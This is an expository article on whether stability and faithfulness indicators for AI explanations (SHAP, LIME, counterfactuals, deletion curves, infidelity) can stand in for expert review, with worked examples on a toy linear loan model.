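# Stability and faithfulness measures as stand-ins for expert judgement of AI explanations

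## Explanations, automatic indicators and expert review

Most modern machine-learning models output a prediction without explaining how they arrived at it. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to explain these predictions, usually by attaching an explanation to each one, such as a list of the inputs that mattered or a few sentences of text. The usual reason for wanting explanations, given by Sun (2026) in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, is that knowing how a model got its answer helps people in high-stakes work decide whether to rely on it.

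Explanations are approximations, though, and some are bad. A loan officer might receive a thousand predictions, each with an explanation, but have time to check only a hundred. The officer could pick a hundred at random. Alternatively, a program could automatically compute a score for every explanation and send the officer the hundred with the worst scores. Such a score is called an *indicator*. It is a *proxy* when it stands in for the officer's judgement, and using it to choose which cases the officer sees is called *triage*.

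*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) identifies stability and faithfulness as the most widely adopted indicators. Stability is whether an explanation stays the same when it should, and faithfulness is whether it matches what the model does. A computer can estimate both, but it is much less obvious that they pick out the explanations an expert would object to.

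### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Suppose the lender's model has four features and computes

log-odds = 2·income − 1.5·debt + 0.5·tenure + 0·region

where tenure is time in the current job. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that the applicant will repay, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)) turns them into a probability. Each feature sits on a scale where the average applicant, the baseline, has the value 0.

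An applicant for whom every feature equals 1 has log-odds of 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1, or a probability of 0.731. The baseline applicant has log-odds of 0 and a probability of 0.5. Region has a weight of zero, so it does not affect any of the model's predictions.

### Kinds of explanation

An *attribution* gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one prediction. For this applicant the attributions are (2, −1.5, 0.5, 0), in the order of the formula. They add up to 1, the gap between her log-odds and the baseline's. These scores leave little room for dispute because the model is a plain sum. In most models the features interact, which makes it unclear how much each one contributed.

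SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides a prediction among its features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. The method starts from the average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, and records how far the prediction moves at each step. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. Lundberg and Lee use a toy "sickness score" that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if both, and 0 if neither. For a patient with both, revealing the fever first adds 5 and the cough then takes away 3; in the other order the numbers swap. Each symptom therefore gets (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the two scores add up to the output of 2. The number of feature combinations doubles with every extra feature, so software usually works from a sample of them. For a linear model with independent features,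 each score is weight × (value − average value), which gives the loan applicant's (2, −1.5, 0.5, 0). Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable-sounding conditions at once, one being that the scores add up to the output. The proof assumes some way of "removing" a feature, which still has to be chosen.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a model's output on a single input. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by switching off random sets of features, such as words in a text or patches of an image. It runs the model on every copy and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. If LIME fitted the loan model's log-odds with "off" meaning the baseline value, it would recover (2, −1.5, 0.5,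 0), because the log-odds are already linear. With a more complicated model, the fit holds only near the input, and the attributions depend somewhat on which copies are randomly drawn, so two runs on the same applicant can disagree. The same is true of Kernel SHAP, a popular version of SHAP that Lundberg and Lee obtained by finding the weights under which LIME's regression returns Shapley values.

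A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed version of the input that would have received a different prediction, ideally with as small a change as possible. The standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), is also a loan. The bank refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved the loan at £45,000. If the toy lender approves anyone whose probability is above 0.5, our applicant gets her loan, but she would lose it if her income fell from 1 to 0.5 or her debt rose from 1 to about 1.67. Which change is smaller depends on how we compare a unit of income with a unit of debt. Wachter and colleagues leave that choice to be made case by case. They suggest that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the single closest one, partly because some of a person's circumstances are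 easier to change than others.

Written explanations are free text. Sun sorts them by whether the system predicts first, explains first, or does both together. They include chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out steps before its answer, although researchers introduced it mainly to get better answers. "Her income comfortably outweighs her debts" is a good written explanation of the loan prediction, but a language model could produce that sentence even if the weights of 2 and −1.5 had no influence on it, and one cannot test it by deleting it from the input, as one can with a highlighted word. Short descriptions of what a single neuron or internal feature of a network responds to are also written explanations, but they explain a part of the model instead of one prediction.

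### What can be wrong with an explanation

A wrong prediction and a bad explanation are separate failures. If the model predicts that the applicant will repay and she defaults, the prediction was wrong, but (2, −1.5, 0.5, 0) still describes exactly how the model reached it. If she repays but the software had named region as the main reason for the prediction, the prediction was right and the explanation was false.

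A correct prediction can also rest on an irrelevant feature. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier with this flaw, using 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, and ten of the students trusted it. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only three did. The same paper describes a less artificial case, a text classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%.

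So is the patch of snow a good explanation or a bad one? It depends on which property one has in mind.

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the model actually relies on. The snow explanation is faithful. One can check faithfulness for the loan model by reading its weights, but nobody can read a large network that way. Indicators therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the features that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. Sun points out that these tests are themselves proxies and rest on different assumptions.

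*Plausibility* is how far an explanation agrees with what a knowledgeable person would accept as a reason. The snow explanation is implausible because no zoologist would accept it. Testing plausibility requires a person, or at least a record of what people have said. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that plausibility and faithfulness need separate tests. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. They suggest that the worst combination may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing but false explanation for the model's reasoning.

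*Stability* is how little an explanation changes over repeated runs, small changes to the input, or retraining of the model. If LIME gave the applicant's income a score of 2.1 on Monday and 0.6 on Tuesday, at least one of those scores would be misleading. Terms vary, and *Unifying VXAI*, a review of automatic measures by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), uses "consistency" for repeated runs and "continuity" for similar inputs. Stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good, because a program that gave every applicant the scores (1, 1, 1, 1) would be perfectly stable and worthless. Instability is more informative. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this idea to the assumption that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it makes similar decisions on them. If that holds, an explanation that changes sharply between such inputs cannot be tracking the model's reasoning.

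It seems reasonable to expect stability or faithfulness to predict an expert's judgement when the model has learned sensible reasons. A faithful explanation will then list those reasons, and the expert will approve. An unfaithful or unstable one will be closer to noise, which tends to look wrong. The snow classifier has not learned sensible reasons, so the more faithful its explanation, the worse it looks to anyone who knows about wolves. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that faithfulness and plausibility need not correlate. They add that a person who sees a strange explanation cannot confidently tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

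Expert approval can also mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because the nicer-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasons. A reviewer's high ratings may likewise reflect a correct prediction more than a good explanation.

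### Comparing an indicator with an expert

Indicators are attractive mostly because they take less time and money than human evaluation, which, as Sun notes, researchers often run on only a small subset of the explanations they generate. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that proposed an automatic measure or a variant of one, and sorted them into 41 groups. Few of these measures come with a threshold that separates good explanations from bad, so a faithfulness of 0.6 means little in isolation. Researchers can, however, rank explanations by the indicator and by expert rating, and see how well the two rankings agree.

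Here are five invented explanations, with an expert's rating from 1 to 5 and an indicator for which higher is supposedly better.

| Explanation | Expert rating | Expert rank | Indicator | Indicator rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0.7 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |

*Rank correlation* measures the agreement between the two orders on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Two common versions are Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. Rho is calculated from the difference in rank for each item, here 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 6. With n items and no ties, rho is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares)/(n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Tau, again with no ties, is the share of pairs that the two orders rank the same way minus the share they rank the opposite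 way. Five explanations make ten pairs. The expert and the indicator order eight of them the same way and two (B with C, B with D) the opposite way, so tau is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Because rho and tau can differ on the same data, a rho from one study should not be compared with a tau from another.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits cases where the expert's verdict is simply good or bad. It is the chance that the indicator ranks a random good explanation above a random bad one. If ratings of 3 and up count as good, there are three good explanations and two bad ones, which make six good–bad pairs. The indicator ranks five of these pairs correctly but wrongly places B below D, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that the indicator tends to rank bad explanations above good ones.

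Sending the officer the predictions the model is least sure of, instead of using explanation indicators, does not appear to be a reliable way to find bad explanations. Stradiotti and colleagues tested this approach on a model that estimates the chance of a football shot becoming a goal. People who knew the sport rated the explanations, and the model's confidence separated the well-rated ones from the badly rated ones with an AUROC of 0.46, no better than chance. On a sleep-stage dataset, where the researchers simulated the quality labels, the AUROC was 0.24, so the more confident predictions tended to have the worse explanations.

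Stradiotti and colleagues propose a *rejector*, a model that withholds a prediction and its explanation when the explanation looks poor, and passes the case to a person. Ribeiro and colleagues had also worked with a fixed budget of explanations that someone is willing to read, but their procedure picks a varied set to show how the model behaves overall, whereas the loan officer needs to find the bad explanations.

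For that purpose, the officer needs to know whether an indicator tracks the ratings an expert would give, and whether it is good enough to order a review queue. The first doesn't guarantee the second, because a high rank correlation can come mostly from sorting acceptable explanations among themselves, which doesn't help someone who only sees the bottom hundred. But a fairly weak indicator might still be better than choosing a hundred at random.

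## How stability is measured

A stability score compares an explanation with a second explanation of the same prediction, or of a nearly identical one. Its meaning depends on what differs between the two, and there are four main possibilities.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a large shift in the explanation suggests | What one live case requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explainer's random draws | Model, input, method | The explainer drew too few samples | A few reruns |
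| The input, slightly | Model, method | The explainer or the model is jumpy near this input | Explanations of some altered copies |
| The training run | Training data, input, method | Equally good models use different reasons | A stock of retrained models |
| The explanation method | Model, input | One method is wrong, or the two answer different questions | One run of a second method |

The loan officer's software could compute three of these for any new application. Retraining requires the training data and a lot of initial computation, but then each application needs only one explanation per model.

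The terminology is inconsistent. Gawantka, Just and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Evaluating the Stability of XAI Explanations*, found that "identity", "reliability" and "consistency" are all used to describe explanations of identical inputs. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses "stability" differently, to mean the probability that a prediction stays the same when more features are added to those an explanation selected.

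### Running the explainer again

Stradiotti and colleagues turn the random variation of LIME and Kernel SHAP into an indicator by generating ten explanations of a prediction and averaging their similarity:

stability(z) = average of Sim(z, z′)

Here z is the explanation under test, z′ is a rerun, and Sim is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when one list of scores is an increasing linear function of the other and 0 when the two have no linear relation.

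Suppose a rerun for the loan applicant gives (1.8, −1.9, 0.5, 0) instead of (2, −1.5, 0.5, 0). The correlation is 0.99, but debt now has the largest score in absolute value instead of income, so an officer who reads only the top reason would see a different reason. Adding the same constant to every score also leaves the correlation unchanged. A rerun of (3, −0.5, 1.5, 1) would correlate perfectly with the original, although region would have gone from irrelevant to twice as important as debt.

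Gawantka and colleagues run the explainer c times and give each feature its own interval, μ ± 1.96·σ/√c, where μ is the feature's mean score and σ the standard deviation. This interval shows how precisely the runs estimate the mean. If σ is 0.3, the interval is ±0.19 after ten runs and ±0.02 after a thousand, but the score from a single run still typically differs from the mean by about 0.3. The standard deviation is therefore the relevant measure for an officer who sees the output of one run.

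A single run can also give an interval for each feature's attribution. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, treat the linear fit inside LIME or Kernel SHAP as a statistical estimate. They assume that the model's output on an altered copy z is φ·z + ε, where φ holds the attributions and the error ε has variance σ²/π(z). The weight π(z) sets how much each copy counts in the fit, and in LIME it is largest for the copies closest to the original. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution for φ, centred on the ordinary LIME or Kernel SHAP attributions. The middle 95% of the distribution for each feature is a *credible interval*, which contains that feature's attribution with 95% probability if the assumptions hold.

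For one defendant in COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal records, the intervals around the features' importance scores overlapped too much with 100 altered copies to show which feature mattered most. With 2,000 copies, being female clearly ranked first. Slack and colleagues also compared the 95% intervals from 100 copies with the scores from 10,000 copies. Depending on the dataset, the intervals contained those scores 91% to 97% of the time for the LIME version and 88% to 98% for the SHAP version.

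They also derive how many more copies a case needs:

G = 4s² / (π̄ × (W/1.96)²) − S

S is the number of copies so far, s² the weighted squared error of the fit, π̄ the average weight of the copies, and W the tolerated margin on either side of a score at 95% confidence. With S = 200, s² = 0.25 and π̄ = 0.5, a margin of 0.1 requires about 570 more copies and a margin of 0.05 about 2,870. On images of the handwritten digit 4, the number needed ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting and up to 20,000 at stricter ones. A large G means the scores are hard to estimate precisely, so G might itself be a useful indicator.

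These intervals account only for sampling error. If the model curves sharply near the input, a straight-line fit can have narrow intervals and still describe the model poorly, as Slack and colleagues acknowledge.

Often the officer only needs to know whether the order of the reasons is settled. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run an explainer 50 times per case and estimate a distribution of scores for each feature. The distance d between two distributions is 1 minus their shared area divided by their combined area, so it is 1 when they don't overlap at all. An explanation is *k-stable* if its top k features, and no more, are all at least a chosen distance apart, 0.9 in their experiments. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and centres Δ apart,

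d = (2Φ(q) − 1)/Φ(q), with q = Δ/(2σ)

where Φ(q) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below q. The sizes of the applicant's income and debt scores are 0.5 apart. If σ is 0.1, d is 0.99 and income is safely first. If σ is 0.25, d is 0.81 and the order fails the test. A laxer threshold would pass it, and Conti and colleagues say that no threshold is best for every use. The number of runs mattered less. On most of their datasets, five runs gave much the same distances as 50.

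All these measures improve when the explainer draws more samples. On two of the four datasets that Conti and colleagues used, SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run, so its rankings were perfectly stable. Some explainers have no randomness at all. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) points out that SHAP always gives the same explanation for a given logistic regression model, such as the loan model. Rerunning the explainer then gives every case a perfect stability score, so the scores can't be used to choose a hundred cases to review.

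### Changing the input slightly

Nearly identical applications should normally get nearly identical explanations. A "poorer copy" of the applicant has income 0.8 and debt 1.1 instead of 1 and 1. Her exact attributions are (1.6, −1.65, 0.5, 0), and the lender still approves her, at a probability of 0.61.

Ranked by size of score, the features were originally income, debt, tenure, region. The order is now debt, income, tenure, region. Only one of the six pairs of features, income and debt, has switched, so Kendall's tau is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. Another copy, with a tenure of 1.1 instead of 1, keeps the original order and has a tau of 1. The average tau over the two copies is 0.83.

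*Top-k overlap* is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two explanations have in common. The poorer copy scores 0 if k is 1 and 1 if k is 2, because its top two features have swapped places. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) defines this measure along with stricter versions that also require the same position or the same sign. If the features must hold the same position, the poorer copy scores 0 for either k.

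Rankings discard the sizes of the scores and of the change in the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, use both, in a *local Lipschitz ratio*:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

The bars mean straight-line distance and e(x) is the explanation of input x. The poorer copy is 0.224 away from the applicant and its explanation is 0.427 away from hers, a ratio of 1.91. For the longer-tenure copy the ratio is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The maximum over all nearby inputs is 2, reached by changing income alone, because the model multiplies income by 2. So even a perfect explanation of a very simple model has a ratio well above zero. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal, and they use the ratio only to compare methods.

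Finding the worst x′ takes a search, which the paper limits to 40 evaluations for LIME and SHAP because these methods are slow. Some features, such as job category, cannot change by a small amount, so for those the paper takes the maximum over real cases in the test data that lie within ε of x. In one image example, the original and altered photographs of a bull mastiff look the same to a person, and the classifier's confidence is 0.7308 for one and 0.7307 for the other. The maps of important pixels, however, are very different.

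Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the division and define *maximum sensitivity*:

SENS(x, r) = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

For the loan model, maximum sensitivity is 2r, or 0.2 at a radius of 0.1 and 0.5 at a radius of 0.25. It never exceeds r times the Lipschitz ratio for the same neighbourhood. Yeh and colleagues prefer it because the ratio can be infinite for some neural networks, whose gradients jump from one value to another, whereas maximum sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores do. Random sampling is enough to estimate it, but adding sampled copies can raise the estimate and never lower it, so two published figures are comparable only if they share a radius, a distance measure and a sample size.

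### When the explanation ought to change

In the example of the poorer copy, her income did contribute less and her debt more. Tau was only 0.67 because the attributions correctly reflected this change.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object to the Lipschitz ratio on similar grounds. It assumes that the model behaves alike on similar inputs. In a small network they trained, some slightly altered points kept their predicted class, but the network's internal representation of them had moved close to that of the other class. An explanation *should* change there. Their remedy is to divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's behaviour. The version that uses the model's output is

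ROS(x) = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′))/e(x)‖ / max(‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, ε_min)

where h is the raw output (the log-odds, for the loan model), ε_min is a small floor that prevents division by zero, and only altered inputs with the same predicted class count. The top line is a percentage change, feature by feature. *Relative input stability* has the percentage change in the input on the bottom line, and *relative representation stability* has the percentage change in the network's internal representation. Despite the names, higher values mean less stability.

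The calculation omits the applicant's region score because it is 0 and so has no percentage change. For the poorer copy, the income score shrinks by 20% and the debt score grows by 10%, which makes the numerator 0.224. The inputs changed by the same percentages, so relative input stability is exactly 1. The log-odds fell by 0.55, so relative output stability (ROS) is 0.224 / 0.55, or 0.41.

However, ROS can be high even for a correct explanation, because two inputs can produce the same output for different reasons. If the applicant's income is 1.3 and her debt is 1.4, the two changes cancel and her log-odds stay at 1. Her attributions change by 30% and 40%, so the numerator is 0.5, while the denominator falls to its floor. If the floor is 0.01, ROS is 50, even though the explanation is exactly right. In a neural network, the internal representation might reveal the difference, but computing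 it requires access to the network.

Agarwal and colleagues tried all three versions on 100 test cases per dataset, with 50 altered copies of each case. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output versions. It averages the model's gradient, or slope with respect to each feature, over many noisy copies of the input.

Low stability can therefore come from the model as well as the explainer. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME, the Lipschitz ratio is at most M/(2σ), where M is the steepest slope of the model and σ is the width of the noise that the explainer adds. The bound rises in proportion to the model's steepest slope and falls as the noise widens.

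Whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not depends on its purpose, according to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. Someone debugging the model wants to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. Someone trying to learn about the thing the model predicts needs the influences that hold up across similar cases, so the explanation may have to be steadier than the model. A loan officer has a bit of both purposes. An erratic model and an erratic explainer are each a good reason to look at a case, but the officer should distrust the decision if the model is erratic and only the explanation if the explainer is.

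### Retraining the model

Two models can be equally accurate, agree on a prediction and still rely on different things. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025) trained 200 copies of a French language model to tell news articles from opinion pieces, changing only the random seed. They kept the 100 most accurate, whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and explained only texts on which all 100 agreed. The explanations gave each word a relevance score.

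One analysis compared each model's seven highest-scoring words in a 51-word text. When training adjusted only the final classification layer, the top seven words for all 100 models came from the same ten words. When training adjusted the whole network, most words in the text were in the top seven for at least one model.

Bogaert and colleagues compare two measures of stability. The *signal-to-noise ratio* divides the variance of the words' mean scores by the average variance of each word's score across models. The other measure is the average correlation between each model's explanation and the mean explanation. Suppose two models score three words (4, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 0). Both rank the words in the same order and correlate perfectly with the mean, (3, 2, 1). If the scores are instead (4, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 0), the mean and each word's variance stay the same, so the signal-to-noise ratio is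 still 0.67. But the models now give different words the highest score, and the average correlation drops from 1 to 0.65. Bogaert and colleagues therefore recommend the correlation, together with plots of each word's scores because the correlation doesn't detect shifts that affect all words equally.

Retraining a model can change its explanations far more than rerunning the explainer does. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes an experiment on models of student performance in four courses, with 100 students per course. Feature scores for the same students varied widely across five models that differed only in their seed, but much less across five runs of the explainer on one model. A stability measure based only on rerunning the explainer would have missed most of this variation.

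Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, report that how much retraining changes a model's explanations also depends on the syntactic context, the classes and the task. One class of texts may contain words that identify it, while another is recognisable only by the absence of those words, and explanations for the two are not equally sensitive to retraining. A stability cut-off tuned on one class could therefore flag too many or too few cases in another.

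Training involves other arbitrary choices besides the seed. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* also varies the model's settings within an acceptable range and treats the resulting explanations as a population to sample from. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares different types of model, such as decision trees and linear models, that make equivalent predictions. In a test that removed training randomness, models of the same type agreed perfectly on the ranking of features, while models of different types often did not. However, neural networks also disagreed noticeably among themselves.

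This instability doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful. Each of the 100 language models may reach its decision differently, and each explanation may describe its own model correctly. The applicant is asking about the one model her loan depended on. But if an equally good model would have approved her on different grounds, the officer has less reason to treat the stated grounds as facts about her creditworthiness. Few lenders will train 100 models to check for this instability, so predicting it from the model's own uncertainty is an attractive shortcut.

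### Switching the explanation method

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates variation within one method, over reruns of the same training and explanation process, from disagreement between methods applied to one model. Krishna and colleagues studied disagreement between methods. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 of whom had often seen them disagree. Disagreement meant a difference in the top features, their order or their signs. All but one of the data scientists thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, which rules out using distance-based measures like maximum sensitivity to compare methods.

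Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in multiple cases. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole patches, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. In an online study, the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

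Two methods can disagree and both be right. Suppose an applicant has an income of 0.5 and a debt of 1. SHAP gives these features scores of 1 and −1.5, so debt ranks first. A gradient method reports the model's slopes, 2 and −1.5, so income ranks first. Both are right because SHAP measures how much each feature moved this applicant's prediction away from the average, while the gradient measures how much a further change in each feature would move it. A low top-k overlap between two methods is stronger evidence of an error if they are supposed to measure the same thing.

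### Stable and wrong

For the loan model, the gradient explanation is (2, −1.5, 0.5, 0) for every applicant, so its maximum sensitivity is zero, the best possible value. The worthless program that gives everyone (1, 1, 1, 1) does equally well. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation, however nonsensical, always minimises sensitivity. Conti and colleagues show that an explainer that returns the same arbitrary scores on every run gets the highest possible k-stability, provided the scores are distinct.

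One safeguard is to check that the explanation changes when it should. Yeh and colleagues replaced the final layer of an image classifier with random weights and explained its predictions again. For the plain gradient method, the rank correlation between the explanations before and after was 0.17, or 0.57 ignoring the signs of the scores. A constant explanation would have scored 1, so this check would have detected it.

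Moderate smoothing, which is meant to make explanations more stable, does not seem to push them towards the useless constant. When Yeh and colleagues averaged gradient explanations over noisy copies of handwritten digits, maximum sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23, and their measure of faithfulness error fell from 4.12 to 1.84. On colour photographs, smoothing reduced that error slightly and did not change sensitivity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that stability and faithfulness are not strictly opposed.

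### Combining the measures

An explanation can survive one kind of change and fail another, so some researchers combine several tests. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an Explanation Reliability Index:

ERI(x) = 1/(1 + Δ(x))

The drift Δ(x) is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations produced after a small, ordinary change. Separate versions cover input noise, redundant features (such as the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit), retraining, shifts in the data, and successive moments in a time series. Another formula can combine these versions into one number.

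Taking an average makes the index less dependent than maximum sensitivity on a single copy with an unusually large drift. But the index still depends on the units of the distance measure. If the poorer copy were the only change tried, straight-line distance would give a drift of 0.427 and an index of 0.70. Multiplying all the attributions by 100 would lower the index to 0.02 without changing anything of substance, so the distance measure has to correct for scale before the index can be used to compare explainers. A merged score can also hide the reason for a failure. The officer would want to know whether the explanation changed because of a rounding error in the applicant's income or because the bank retrained its model.

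SHAP and gradient-based methods were often unstable in the benchmark tests that Sengupta and colleagues ran. Mutual information and a related statistic were among the measures with consistently higher reliability. Both describe how strongly a feature and the model's output are associated over a whole dataset, so they give every applicant the same score, which leaves little room for instability. Sengupta and colleagues include them only as reference points because neither explains individual predictions.

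## How faithfulness is measured

The program that gives every applicant the scores (1, 1, 1, 1) looks perfectly stable because stability tests only compare explanations with one another. A faithfulness test compares an explanation with the model, usually by changing the features that the explanation ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the prediction should change a lot, and it should barely change when researchers alter only the lowest-ranked features.

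In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's output for input x, such as the applicant's probability of repaying. "Removing" a feature means replacing its value with a baseline. For the loan applicant, the baseline is the average, which is 0.

### Removing features one at a time

A *deletion curve* shows how the model's output changes as features are removed, most important first. The applicant's exact attributions, (2, −1.5, 0.5, 0), can be ranked from highest to lowest by either absolute value or signed value.

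| Features removed | Order by size | Probability | Order from highest to lowest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.731 | | 0.731 |
| 1 | income | 0.269 | income | 0.269 |
| 2 | debt | 0.622 | tenure | 0.182 |
| 3 | tenure | 0.500 | region | 0.182 |
| 4 | region | 0.500 | debt | 0.500 |

Removing income lowers the probability from 0.731 to 0.269, a drop of 0.462. Removing debt next raises it to 0.622, because her debt had been lowering it.

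The usual score is the area under the curve, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1. A low area is supposed to mean a faithful explanation. The same correct attributions give an area of 0.502 when ranked by absolute size and 0.312 when ranked from highest to lowest. An explanation that wrongly puts region first, followed by income, tenure and debt, gets 0.449, which is a better score than the correct explanation gets when ranked by absolute size.

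The *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC, averages the drops instead:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × sum of [s(x) − s(x_k)], for k = 0 to L

Here x_k is the input after k removals and L is the total number of removals. A higher AOPC is better. The applicant's AOPC is 0.207 for the order by size and 0.358 for the other order. Researchers also run this test in reverse, removing the least relevant feature first, in which case a lower value is better.

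An *insertion curve* starts from the baseline and restores features, most important first, so an explanation with a larger area under the curve counts as more faithful. Restoring income alone raises the applicant's score from 0.5 to 0.881, which is higher than the 0.731 for her full application, again because her debt is missing.

A high score can be good in one paper and bad in another, even when both scores have the same name. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of a text's tokens at each of 20 steps and measures the probability that the predicted class flips, instead of how far the probability of that class falls. With this measure, a high area under the deletion curve is good and a high area under the insertion curve is bad.

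### Removing or keeping a fixed set

Some explanations simply name a set of features, R. Two measures from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of text models, test such a set with one comparison each:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important features should lower the prediction. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low. If R contains only income, comprehensiveness is 0.462 and sufficiency is 0.731 − 0.881 = −0.150, which is better than a perfect score of zero. Adding debt to R makes the explanation more complete but worsens both scores, to 0.109.

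Some measures ignore the direction of the change in output. The *prediction gap on important features* adds random noise to the top features and averages |s(x) − s(x′)|, where x′ is the altered input. Debt then counts as important whether changing it raises or lowers the output.

The faithfulness score that Stradiotti and colleagues feed to their rejector also uses absolute changes:

suf = average |s(x) − s(x′)| when x′ alters the features with a score of zero

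nec = average |s(x) − s(x′)| when x′ alters the features with a non-zero score

faithfulness = 2ab/(a + b), with a = exp(−suf) and b = 1 − exp(−nec)

The last line is the harmonic mean of a and b, so it is low whenever either is low. Stradiotti and colleagues sample many replacement values, but this example uses only the baseline to keep the arithmetic short. Changing the applicant's region does not change the probability, so suf is 0 and a is 1. Setting her other three features to the baseline changes the probability by 0.231, so b is 0.206 and the faithfulness of the correct explanation is 0.34. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so no explanation of a classifier can score above about 0.77.

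The useless explanation (1, 1, 1, 1) also gets 0.34, because the formula only distinguishes zero scores from non-zero ones, and region has no effect whether its score is zero or not. An explanation with a non-zero score only for income gets 0.52, even though it leaves out debt and tenure. It scores higher because removing income alone changes the prediction more than removing income and debt together. Taking absolute values doesn't fix this when features with opposite effects are removed together.

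### Predicting how much the output changes

Attributions are numbers, so a stricter test is whether they predict the size of each change. *Infidelity* is the measure of faithfulness error that Yeh and colleagues reported alongside maximum sensitivity:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here, I is a random change to the input, φ holds the attributions, and φ·I is the drop in output that they predict. A perfect explanation has an infidelity of 0. If s is the loan model's log-odds, the applicant's correct attributions have an infidelity of 0 for any changes. The attributions (1, 1, 1, 1) have an infidelity of 2.125 if the test removes one feature at a time.

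The attributions must be in the same units as s, though. If s is the probability and the attributions are in log-odds, the correct explanation has an infidelity of 1.06, worse than the 0.88 for (1, 1, 1, 1). The formula also treats each score as a slope. If an applicant has an income of 0.5, the correct SHAP score for income is 1, but the formula multiplies that by the change of 0.5 and predicts half the true drop.

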